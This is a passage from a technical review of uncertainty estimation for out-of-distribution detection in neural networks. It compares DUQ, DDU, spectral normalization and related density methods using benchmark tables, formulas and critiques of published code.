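| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 0.944 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
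| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

The best penalty weight raised the AUROC on MNIST by only 0.007. This is weak evidence that the penalty helps, because the standard deviation across runs was 0.004 without the penalty and 0.007 with it. Weights of 0.2 and above gave lower AUROCs on MNIST than no penalty.

DUQ's output layer and loss mattered far more than the gradient penalty. A softmax network with the same feature extractor scored 0.843, and an ensemble of five such networks scored 0.861. Replacing softmax with distances to centroids thus accounts for 0.105 of DUQ's 0.112 lead over a single softmax network.

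### Animals and vehicles against house numbers

On CIFAR-10, the penalty made a large difference. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network with residual connections, and used SVHN house numbers as OOD inputs. Without the penalty, DUQ had an AUROC of 0.861, below a softmax network's 0.906. With λ = 0.5, DUQ reached 0.927. The penalty also reduced the standard deviation across runs from 0.032 to 0.013.

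| Method | Clothing against digits | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with the chosen penalty | 0.955 (λ = 0.05) | 0.927 (λ = 0.5) |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.930 |

The method in the last row fits a generative model to the images themselves, which takes more computation to train. Larger ensembles did even better on CIFAR-10. Ten networks reached 0.941, though fifteen reached only 0.942. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the more complex photographs allow the networks in an ensemble to differ more.

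They offer a similar explanation for the penalty's effect. Photographs of one class vary a great deal, so the loss pushes the network more strongly to collapse diverse images onto the same centroid. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different networks, and the CIFAR-10 results cover only two penalty weights. The weight that helped on CIFAR-10 did harm on MNIST, where it gave the lowest AUROC of all.

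Even with the penalty, DUQ placed some images of house numbers as close to a centroid as ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Most CIFAR-10 images had certainty scores close to 1, while the scores of house numbers were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.

DUQ lost its advantage over softmax when Mukhoti and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger network, a Wide-ResNet-28-10, and averaged 25 runs. DUQ's AUROC on SVHN rose slightly to 0.937, but that of softmax entropy rose to 0.944. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images more closely. There, DUQ scored 0.859 and softmax entropy scored 0.894. In the *probly* benchmark, DUQ was also slightly worse than an ordinary network at detecting OOD inputs after training on CIFAR-10.

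### Choosing the settings without OOD data

Developers have to choose the length scale and the penalty weight λ using data other than the OOD inputs, because if they already had examples of those inputs, they could train a classifier to recognise them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues first set λ to zero and chose the length scale that gave the best validation accuracy.

Accuracy cannot guide the choice of λ in the same way, because it tends to fall as the penalty grows and so would favour little or no penalty. For the clothing network, they used NotMNIST as a substitute OOD dataset and chose the λ with the best AUROC on it. They report that this λ was also best for MNIST. But at the reported precision, λ values of 0.05 and 0.5 tie at 0.946 on NotMNIST, while their AUROCs on MNIST are 0.955 and 0.932. The standard deviations on NotMNIST were 0.018 and 0.014, so the NotMNIST results were hardly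 enough to distinguish a helpful λ from a harmful one.

For CIFAR-10, they chose the weight without using an extra dataset. They picked the weight for which the certainty score best separated correctly classified validation images from misclassified ones, again measured by AUROC. This method needs only labelled examples of the known classes, so it is practical when nobody can anticipate the unfamiliar inputs, such as a new disease on a brain scan. But misclassified images are often ambiguous rather than unfamiliar, so the best weight for detecting errors may not be the best for detecting OOD inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that the chosen weight also worked for detecting SVHN images, but one pair of datasets is little evidence that this holds in general.

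### Accuracy and computing time

The penalty reduced DUQ's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by one percentage point, to 93.2%, increasing its errors by about one sixth. An ensemble of softmax networks reached 95.2%. Some loss is expected because the penalty makes the network respond to input changes that may be irrelevant to the class.

The penalty also made training much slower. On one graphics card, a pass through the training data took 21 seconds for a softmax network, 27 seconds for DUQ without the penalty and 103 seconds with it. With the penalty, each training step has to compute the gradient of S with respect to the input and then differentiate that gradient with respect to the weights. An ensemble of five networks took 105 seconds, about as long as DUQ with the penalty.

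DUQ saves computation at test time, when it no longer needs the gradient. It was 25% slower than a single softmax network but about four times as fast as the ensemble. However, choosing λ requires extra training runs that an ordinary ensemble doesn't need.

Mukhoti and colleagues prefer spectral normalization partly because it is much faster than the gradient penalty and makes training more stable.

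### Building the constraint into the network

*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces the penalty with a feature extractor that is bi-Lipschitz by construction. Two settings, α and β, limit how much the network can shrink or stretch distances. On the two moons dataset, raising α tightened the region of high certainty around the data, and the best version had a tighter region than DUQ with its penalty. The settings were chosen using only the training data, by taking the largest α among those with the highest accuracy.

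On Fashion-MNIST, the new extractor raised the AUROC from 0.862 to 0.896 against MNIST digits and from 0.900 to 0.964 against NotMNIST letters. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.9%. But the baseline was weak. The original DUQ had an accuracy of 92.4% and an AUROC of 0.955 against MNIST, so the improved version still did worse against MNIST than the 2020 network without any penalty.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the lower bound, the part of the condition that rules out feature collapse. It set α to 0, which appears to leave only the upper bound. The construction also requires solving an optimization problem in each forward pass, and one training iteration takes roughly ten times as much computation as it does for an ordinary network. That removes much of the reason for using a single network instead of an ensemble.

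### Trouble with many classes

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUQ on image datasets with ten classes. Mukhoti and colleagues tried to train it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but its yes-or-no loss did not converge, so they left it out of their comparison.

The gradient penalty is probably not the only difficulty, because Padhy and colleagues did not use one and still had trouble training a similar distance-based loss on many classes.

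A more recent failure comes from the *probly* benchmark of November 2026, which tested methods on active learning. In active learning, a model repeatedly selects the unlabelled examples whose labels would help it most, then retrains with the new labels. One task was to recognise 26 capital letters from a table of numerical measurements. Each run began with 1,000 labelled rows and added 1,000 in each of ten rounds. The score is the test accuracy averaged over the eleven training sizes and ten runs.

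DUQ scored 0.202, while an ordinary network that received randomly chosen rows scored 0.934. Guessing would score about 0.04, so DUQ had learned only a little.

The score measures accuracy, not the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so a low value could come from poor training or from a poor choice of rows. Poor training is much more likely, because DUQ had labels for 11,000 of the 16,000 available rows by the last round, and even a bad selection of that size should have been enough to learn most of the letters.

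The reason training failed is less clear. DUQ did better on tasks with fewer classes. On a tabular dataset with five classes, it scored 0.803, against 0.875 for random selection with an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.824, against 0.794 for random selection. This pattern is consistent with DUQ having trouble with many classes, but the tasks also differ in their data, number of labels and training settings.

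Three methods without centroids or a gradient penalty also failed on the letters:

| Method | What it changes | Score on 26 letters |
|---|---|---|
| HetNet | Adds random noise to the logits, with a spread that depends on the input | 0.157 |
| Evidential deep learning | Predicts a distribution over class probabilities | 0.177 |
| DUQ | Uses distances to centroids, with a gradient penalty | 0.202 |
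| SNGP | Replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process | 0.286 |

All four methods replace the usual output layer or loss, which may make them more sensitive to training settings. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Posterior Network also uses a different output and loss and scored 0.880. The benchmark mostly took each method's settings from its original paper. For DUQ, it used a length scale of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 0.5, which were chosen for photographs rather than tables of measurements.

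Two other settings could have hurt DUQ in particular. The benchmark lists no weight decay for the network it used on tables, although DUQ needed weight decay to keep its centroids from drifting apart. The centroids may also have moved too slowly, because the first round on the letters has only about 800 training steps, and with a momentum of 0.999 they would still keep roughly 45% of their starting position at the end. But the network for the five-class table also had no weight decay and trained for only about 100 steps per round, so neither setting alone is enough to explain the failure. Testing DUQ on the same letters with fewer classes, and with and without the penalty, would help separate these causes.

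## Fitting a Gaussian density to the features after training

DDU avoids the training problems of DUQ because it fits its density after training, without gradient descent. Mukhoti and colleagues could therefore use it on CIFAR-100, where they had failed to train DUQ. Only the feature extractor needs special treatment, to limit feature collapse.

### Preparing the feature extractor

DDU uses a network with residual connections and applies spectral normalization to its convolutional layers, which limits each of these layers to stretching distances by at most a factor of 3. Mukhoti and colleagues chose this limit by cross-validation in an experiment on handwritten digits. Computing a layer's exact maximum stretch at every training step would be slow, so they update an estimate with one step of power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the weights to turn it towards the direction of greatest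 stretch.

The lower bound on distances described earlier requires the learned part g of each block to scale distances by a factor of less than 1, so a limit of 3 is too loose to guarantee it. This limit permits g(x) = −x, which makes the block's output x + g(x) zero for every input. Training is unlikely to produce exactly this function, but DDU does not strictly rule out feature collapse.

DDU also makes two smaller changes so that the features are more sensitive to the input. The first is to the shortcuts, which carry a block's input past its learned layers. A residual network shrinks the image at several points, and the shortcut there has to shrink it too. The usual shortcut does this with a convolution that uses only the top-left pixel of each 2 × 2 patch, while DDU averages all four pixels. If a patch contains 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, changing the 0.8 to 0 lowers the average from 0.5 to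 0.3, but the top-left pixel stays at 0.2. Averaging still misses changes that cancel out within a patch.

DDU's other change is to use a leaky ReLU in the hidden units instead of an ordinary ReLU. An ordinary ReLU turns both −1 and −5 into 0, so the difference between them is lost. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, which gives −0.01 and −0.05.

### One Gaussian per class

After training, DDU fixes the weights, passes the training set through the network once more and records the features z = f(x). For each class c, with N_c of the N training examples, it computes a frequency, a mean and a covariance matrix:

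π_c = N_c / N

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ zᵢ

Σ_c = (1/(N_c − 1)) Σ (zᵢ − μ_c)(zᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ

The sums run over the examples of class c. The covariance matrix has each feature's variance on its diagonal and the covariances between pairs of features elsewhere. This procedure is called Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA). It needs only one round of fitting because the labels show which Gaussian each point belongs to. With unlabelled data, the algorithm would have to work this out itself, which takes many rounds.

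With d features, the density of class c at z is

N(z; μ_c, Σ_c) = exp(−D_c²/2) / ( (2π)^(d/2) · |Σ_c|^(1/2) ),

where D_c² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

D_c is the Mahalanobis distance to the class mean. The determinant |Σ_c| grows with the volume over which the class spreads. The feature density is the sum of the class densities, weighted by class frequency:

q(z) = Σ_c π_c · N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

A low q(z) indicates high epistemic uncertainty, while the softmax layer still makes the prediction.

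### Computing the score

A computer cannot evaluate this sum directly. In one of the digit experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues, the log densities ranged from about −1,000 to 2,000. (They can be positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.) Standard double-precision numbers overflow above about exp(709) and round to zero below about exp(−745). Implementations therefore work with the logarithm of each class's term,

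ℓ_c = log π_c − ½ ( d · log 2π + log |Σ_c| + D_c² ),

and subtract the largest of these, m, before taking exponentials:

log q(z) = m + log Σ_c exp(ℓ_c − m)

Suppose three classes have ℓ_c of 1,000, 998 and 990. Subtracting 1,000 from each and exponentiating gives 1, 0.135 and 0.00005, so log q(z) is 1,000.13. The largest term nearly always dominates. With ten classes, the other nine can add at most log 10, or about 2.3, to the largest ℓ_c.

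Published code does not always match the formulas. Fortuna, a software library that adapts DDU's original code, leaves out the class frequencies π_c. This shifts every score equally if all classes are equally common, so the ranking stays the same. If one class is fifty times as common as another, the omission changes their relative log densities by 3.9, which is still small when log densities range over thousands. The Python listing by Mukhoti and colleagues contains a sign error that would matter far more. It stores the log density as "epistemic uncertainty" and flags high values as OOD, the reverse of their own algorithm, so anyone copying the listing would defer the most familiar inputs.

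### Time and memory

The covariance matrices take up most of the computing resources. The table gives orders of magnitude for N training examples, C classes and d features, with either a separate covariance matrix for each class or a single matrix shared by all classes (a tied covariance).

| | Separate covariances | Tied covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the covariances | N·d² | N·d² |
| Inverting them | C·d³ | d³ |
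| Memory | C·d² | d² + C·d |
| Scoring one input | C·d² | d² + C·d |

With ten classes and 512 features, separate covariance matrices contain 2.6 million numbers, as many as DUQ's class matrices. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, they contain 4.2 billion and take up about 17 gigabytes in single precision. A tied covariance matrix for 2,048 features takes up 17 megabytes.

Fitting the density adds little to the training time, because it takes one pass through the training data, while Mukhoti and colleagues train their CIFAR networks for 350. Having too few examples is often a bigger problem than time or memory. If a class has no more examples than there are feature dimensions, its covariance matrix is singular and cannot be inverted to compute the density.

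### What a density adds to a distance

Density and Mahalanobis distance can rank the same inputs differently. Take two equally common classes in a two-dimensional feature space, far enough apart that they do not overlap. The compact class has covariance I, so its standard deviation is 1 in every direction. The diffuse class has covariance 9I and a standard deviation of 3. A point 2 units from the compact mean and a point 6 units from the diffuse mean both have a Mahalanobis distance of 2 from their own class. Their class densities are

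compact: exp(−2) / (2π · 1) ≈ 0.0215

diffuse: exp(−2) / (2π · 9) ≈ 0.0024

The density is nine times lower in the diffuse class, because the same share of examples covers nine times the area.

The gap grows exponentially with the number of features. With 512 features, a threefold difference in spread would change the density by a factor of 3⁵¹², or about 10²⁴⁴. Real classes differ less than that, but a class whose standard deviation is 5% larger in every direction still has a log density about 25 lower at the same Mahalanobis distance.

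Neither ranking is always right. Density reflects how closely packed the training examples are around a point, so it is closer to measuring a lack of data. But a density threshold tends to defer ordinary members of a varied class. Mahalanobis distance is scaled by each class's own spread, so a large region counts as close to a varied class, including parts where few training examples fell.

With a tied covariance, the determinant is the same for every class. If the classes are also equally common, the nearest class has the highest density, and the two scores rank inputs almost identically.

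In PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm*, the documentation describes the score as the negative log of the mixture density with separate covariances, but the code returns the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance, divided by d. According to a comment in the code, dropping the determinants and class frequencies doesn't change the ranking because they are constant for each class. But they differ between classes, so dropping them can change the ranking, and the two points in the example would get equal scores. An experiment that used this code would not have tested DDU's density.

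### The Mahalanobis method of 2018

DDU simplifies an earlier method. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took classifiers that had already been through ordinary training and fitted Gaussians with a tied covariance to their features:

Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in class c} (zᵢ − μ_c)(zᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ

Their confidence score uses only the nearest class:

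M(x) = max_c ( −D_c² )

They justify the tied covariance by a link with softmax. Expanding the squared distance gives, for each class,

log( π_c · N(z; μ_c, Σ) ) = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c − ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + constant.

The last two terms are the same for all classes, so they cancel when the densities are converted to class probabilities. The rest is a weighted sum of the features plus a number for each class, which is what a softmax layer computes. The cancelled term −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z becomes more negative as z moves away from the origin. Only the density keeps this term, which helps to explain why a density can detect inputs that softmax misses.

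Gaussian features with a tied covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also work well on features with many other distributions. Lee and colleagues claim only that trained features might be Gaussian. As evidence, they assigned test images to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance and matched the accuracy of softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This result is good evidence that the means and the covariance separate the classes, but it provides little evidence about the shape of the density far from the means, where OOD inputs should lie.

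Lee and colleagues added two steps to the basic score. The first changes every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score:

x̂ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓM(x) )

The method then scores x̂ instead of x. This helps if the change improves the scores of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones. The second step computes a score at several layers, each with its own means and tied covariance, and takes a weighted sum of the scores. To keep the covariance matrices small, it first averages each channel over all positions in the image.

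The table shows the effect of both steps for a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as OOD inputs. ODIN is an earlier method that perturbs the input to raise a softmax score.

| Score | AUROC | House numbers rejected when accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.899 | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.939 | 54.5% |
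| with perturbation | 0.983 | 92.3% |
| with several layers | 0.984 | 91.5% |
| with both | 0.991 | 96.4% |

The distance alone beat softmax confidence but not ODIN, so the method's lead over ODIN depended on the additional steps. Those steps also remove much of the method's speed advantage over an ensemble, because the perturbation needs a backward pass and a second forward pass, and the full method repeats the perturbation for every layer.

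The full method also needs examples of images it should reject. Lee and colleagues chose ε and trained the layer weights on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset that they tested on. Since a developer may not have such images, they also tried tuning on adversarial images, which are familiar images altered to fool the classifier. They conclude that performance holds up without OOD data, and for CIFAR-10 against SVHN it mostly did, with an AUROC of 0.955 instead of 0.991. But for the same kind of network trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.844, and the share of SVHN images rejected fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. Softmax confidence still did worse, at 0.795 and 20.3%.

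DDU fits a separate covariance for each class, sums the density over all classes, and drops the 2018 method's input perturbation, extra layers and OOD data. Mukhoti and colleagues suspect that the 2018 method needed these additional steps because nothing constrained its features.

Both methods can in principle take in a new class without retraining the network. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean and covariance from its examples and update the tied matrix:

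Σ ← (C/(C + 1)) · Σ + (1/(C + 1)) · Σ_new

The system then recognises a kind of input that it used to defer, but only if the existing features distinguish the new class from the old ones.

### Other ways to estimate the density

A single Gaussian can fit a class badly. Suppose half of a class's examples lie near −3 on some feature and half near +3, each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 9.25, so its density at 0, where there are no examples, is about 1.6 times its density at the centre of either group. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that more flexible estimators might do better, but chose GDA because it is simple and worked well enough in their experiments.

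Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, fitted five Gaussians per class so that a class could have more than one cluster. They grouped the training examples by the class the network predicted, not by their labels. Before fitting, they used principal component analysis to keep only the directions in which the features vary most. For regression, which has no classes, they replaced the Gaussians with a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible functions that turns a simple density into a complicated one. The method works on any layer of a network trained in the usual way and derives both kinds of uncertainty from the same density.

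With CIFAR-10 as training data and SVHN as OOD data, their last-layer density had an AUROC of 0.736. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this low figure to unconstrained features and to the use of one density for both kinds of uncertainty. Other differences between the experiments may also explain part of the gap with DDU. The last layer had only ten dimensions, far fewer than the features that DDU uses. The networks may also have been weaker or trained differently, since an ensemble of ten in the same experiment scored just 0.723, well below the ensembles in other studies.

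Normalizing flows can also be part of training. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, trained one flow per class together with the feature extractor, which compresses each input to a few numbers. Their model multiplies each class density by the number of training examples in the class to get a pseudo-count:

β_c = N_c · p(z | c)

The method adds 1 to each class's pseudo-count and divides by the new total to get class probabilities. With two classes, pseudo-counts of 50 and 50 give the same probabilities as 0 and 0, one half each. But the new totals differ: 102 indicates an ambiguous input, and 2 an unfamiliar one. Each density integrates to 1, so high values around the training data require low values elsewhere.

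Joint training lets the features adapt to the density, but a developer cannot add the density to a finished classifier without further work. Charpentier and colleagues also tried fitting the flows to an already trained network and using Gaussian mixtures in place of flows. Flows generally did better, though all the estimators performed reasonably well. The pseudo-counts depend on the units of the space, as any density does, so they are not literal counts. In a six-dimensional space, halving every coordinate would multiply them by 64. Charpentier and colleagues place a batch normalization layer after the feature extractor, which controls the scale of the space and made training more stable.

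Nearest-neighbour scores don't rely on an assumed shape for the feature distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) rescales all features to unit length and measures the distance from an input to its k-th nearest training example. A large distance means that few examples lie nearby, so the score is a rough estimate of density. It would handle the class with two groups correctly and needs no labels or matrix inverse, but the system has to store and search the training features. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 512 features, that is 25.6 million numbers, about ten times as many as in DDU's covariance matrices.

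More recently, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) used this score to detect outliers. The study also tried the Henze–Penrose divergence, which measures how well two sets of features separate, and got similar results. This divergence can show that a batch of inputs has shifted, but it doesn't give each input the score that a system needs to decide whether to defer it.

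Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, kept DDU's fit and its spectral normalization but changed how the density affects the output. They rescale the log density using the lowest and highest values among the training examples, d_min and d_max:

s(x) = ( log q(z) − d_min ) / ( d_max − d_min )

They clip values to the range from 0 to 1, multiply the logits by s(x), and apply a softmax to get the class probabilities. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.94 when s is 1, 0.74 when s is 0.5 and one third when s is 0. The prediction therefore becomes uniform far from the training data, as in the worst-case strategy of Liu and colleagues. Unlike DDU, which uses ordinary training, they train the network with an evidential loss, which fits a distribution over class probabilities.

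The rescaling is sensitive to outliers because a single training example sets d_min. If the log densities of the training set run from 1,000 to 2,000, an input with a log density of 0 gets s = 0 and a uniform prediction. If the training set also contains one corrupted image with a log density of −2,000, the same input gets s = 0.5, and the network may predict a class with some confidence. A low percentile of the training densities would be a safer lower limit than the minimum.

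## How much spectral normalization adds to the density score

DDU combines residual connections, spectral normalization and a fitted density. Most modern image networks already have residual connections, and a developer can fit a density to the features of any trained network. Spectral normalization requires training the network differently, so anyone who wants to use an existing network needs to know how much the normalization contributes.

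### One step of spectral normalization

A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, which can stretch distances by at most its largest singular value. Suppose W has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). It sends (1, 1) to (3, 9), which is 6.71 times as long, and (1, −1) to (3, −1), which is 2.24 times as long. These are the largest and smallest factors for this matrix.

Power iteration estimates the largest factor, starting from any vector v of length 1:

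u = Wv / ‖Wv‖

s = ‖Wᵀu‖

v ← Wᵀu / s

With v = (1, 0), the product Wv is (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). Then Wᵀu is (5, 4), and its length gives a first estimate s of 6.40. The new v, about (0.78, 0.62), is closer in direction to (1, 1). A second iteration gives 6.70. Weights change only slightly between training steps, so an implementation can keep v and run one iteration per training step.

If s exceeds the chosen limit c, the layer then uses W · c/s in place of W; otherwise it keeps W. With DDU's limit of 3 and the first estimate of 6.40, the rescaled matrix can still stretch distances by a factor of up to 3.14, because s can be lower than the true value but never higher. Convolutions with 3 × 3 filters need a further approximation, and Postels and colleagues note that the common ones may work poorly.

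Training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 took 1.14 milliseconds per image with softmax, 2.26 with DDU and 3.68 with DUQ.

### Why distances cannot shrink too far in a residual block

Spectral normalization cannot stop feature collapse by itself, because rescaling W changes its effect in every direction by the same factor. In the example, the layer stretches (1, −1) a third as much as (1, 1), both before and after normalization. If a layer sends some direction to zero, it still does so after normalization.

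Residual connections supply the missing lower bound. If the learned part g of a block stretches distances by at most α < 1, the triangle inequality gives

‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α) · ‖x − x′‖.

If two inputs are 10 apart and α = 0.4, the learned part can change that distance by at most 4, so the block's outputs are between 6 and 14 apart.

DDU's limit of 3 per layer is too loose for this proof. Each block in its main network, Wide-ResNet-28-10, has two convolutional layers, which together can stretch distances by up to a factor of 9. Batch normalization layers, which DDU does not constrain, can stretch them further. The proof therefore doesn't explain any benefit that DDU gets from spectral normalization, and only experiments can show whether there is one.

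### DDU against softmax, DUQ and SNGP

The Wide-ResNet comparison in which DUQ scored lower than softmax entropy also included DDU and SNGP, which combines spectral normalization with a Gaussian process. Mukhoti and colleagues trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs from 200 classes. The table gives AUROCs, with the training set first in each heading.

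| Method | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | did not converge | did not converge |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.830 |

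DDU had the highest AUROC of the single-network methods in all five tests and roughly matched the ensemble in most of them. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.0%, the same as the softmax network's.

SNGP's results suggest that spectral normalization alone is not enough for a good score. SNGP did no better than softmax entropy on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and did worse on CIFAR-100 against Tiny-ImageNet. Another comparison tested whether the size of the logits, which softmax cancels, would be enough without a density fit. It used an energy score, the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which keeps that information. The energy score reached 0.946 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, barely above softmax entropy.

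The advantage over softmax entropy varied with the architecture. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it was 0.034 for the Wide-ResNet, 0.024 for a ResNet-110, 0.022 for a DenseNet-121 and 0.010 for a ResNet-50.

All methods did much worse with ImageNet as the training set and ImageNet-O as the OOD set. With a ResNet-50, softmax entropy scored 0.507, an ensemble of three scored up to 0.555, and DDU scored 0.594. With a Wide-ResNet-50-2, softmax entropy scored 0.504 and DDU reached 0.632. These results exaggerate the weakness of softmax, because ImageNet-O contains only images that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to a wrong class. DDU still put about four in ten pairs of familiar and OOD images in the wrong order.

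### Separating the normalization from the density

The comparison with softmax changes both the features and the score. In their ablations, Mukhoti and colleagues computed the softmax and density scores for Wide-ResNets trained with and without spectral normalization.

| Training set and OOD set | Softmax entropy | Softmax entropy, normalized | Density | Density, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
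| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.891 | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.774 | 0.854 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.781 | 0.831 |

The density score and spectral normalization contribute about equally to the improvement over softmax entropy in separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Softmax entropy misorders 5.6% of the pairs of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, the density alone misorders 3.9%, and the density with normalization misorders 2.1%. On the two OOD sets that look more like CIFAR-10, the density alone provides about four fifths of the gain, and normalization adds less than 0.005 AUROC.

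The CIFAR-100 results are less regular. Against SVHN, the density raises the AUROC by 0.101, and normalization adds nothing to it (0.8754 without and 0.8753 with). Against Tiny-ImageNet, the density does worse than softmax entropy without normalization. Normalization lifts the density's AUROC from 0.781 to 0.831, but it also lifts that of softmax entropy to 0.826. Using the density instead of softmax entropy therefore raises the AUROC by only 0.006 on a normalized network and lowers it by 0.034 on an ordinary one.

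Part of this improvement may come from a better classifier, because the normalized network was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100 (81.0% against 80.3%). The CIFAR-100 densities are also less reliable, because each class has at most 500 training images for estimating its covariance.

The apparent effect of spectral normalization in the ablation may also include the effects of DDU's two smaller changes (average pooling in the shortcuts and leaky ReLUs). The ablation's results without normalization are identical to those of the softmax baseline in the main comparison. If that baseline was a standard Wide-ResNet, the normalized network differed from it in these two changes as well as in normalization.

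### Do residual connections matter more?

Mukhoti and colleagues infer from the small effect of spectral normalization that residual connections may contribute more to the density score's performance than normalization does. Their evidence comes from VGG-16, an older convolutional network without residual connections.

| Training set and OOD set | Softmax entropy | Density | Density, normalized | Ensemble of five |
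|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.858 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.928 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.825 | 0.866 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.831 | 0.868 | 0.866 | 0.877 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.767 | 0.757 | 0.760 | 0.796 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.787 |

In VGG-16, which has no residual connections, spectral normalization changed the density score's AUROC by less than 0.004 in every test. This fits the theory that normalization needs residual connections to prevent feature collapse. The density score never beat the VGG-16 ensemble, whereas DDU with a Wide-ResNet usually beat or matched the Wide-ResNet ensemble.

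The VGG-16 results are weaker evidence for residual connections. VGG-16 is a worse classifier than the Wide-ResNet, with an accuracy of 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 73.5% on CIFAR-100, and its softmax entropy also did worse in every test. On CIFAR-10, switching from softmax entropy to the density improved VGG-16's score by 0.035 to 0.041, compared with 0.016 to 0.022 for the unnormalized Wide-ResNet. If missing residual connections had caused severe collapse, VGG-16 should have gained less from the switch.

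Mukhoti and colleagues tested a four-layer network with and without residual connections on the two moons data. DDU, which uses these connections, was confident only near the crescents, while the density failed to give a sensible map for the network without them. That network apparently lacked spectral normalization too, so the test does not show which of the two mattered.

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, compared three versions of the same kind of network: without residual connections, with them, and with them plus spectral normalization. They tested two methods related to DDU: Natural Posterior Network, a successor to Posterior Network that trains its density together with the features, and DUE, which puts a Gaussian process on the features.

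In a toy problem, two classes differed only in their first coordinate. Without constraints, the network lost the second coordinate, as in the feature collapse described earlier. Residual connections alone prevented most of this loss, and adding spectral normalization with a loose limit barely changed the result. This supports Mukhoti and colleagues' view that residual connections do more than normalization to prevent collapse.

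Reducing collapse did not reliably improve OOD detection. Charpentier and colleagues found that the full constraint could help on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but brought no significant improvement on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue. The effect also varied across OOD sets.

The constraint also made networks less accurate on shifted versions of their training data. For example, a network trained on ordinary MNIST digits may later receive coloured ones. Colour doesn't change the digit, so a network that ignores it can still classify the image correctly. Forcing the features to preserve colour makes the change easier to detect, but can also disturb the prediction. A system that defers unfamiliar inputs therefore defers more of them, and could have handled fewer itself.

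Pretraining had a larger and more consistent effect. With a ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, Natural Posterior Network's epistemic score averaged an AUROC of 0.769 over five OOD sets when the feature extractor was pretrained on CIFAR-100, and 0.891 when it was pretrained on ImageNet. Training for longer without separate pretraining gave 0.858. These figures suggest that a developer with a strong pretrained network may gain more from its features than from a distance constraint.

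### Varying the strength of the constraint

If the constraint improves uncertainty estimates, a stronger constraint should improve them more, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this by training small networks on MNIST with different regularization strengths and rotating the test digits by up to 180 degrees. They measured how well each method's uncertainty separated correct predictions from wrong ones, and correlated this with regularization strength.

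| Method | Regularization | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | −0.83 |
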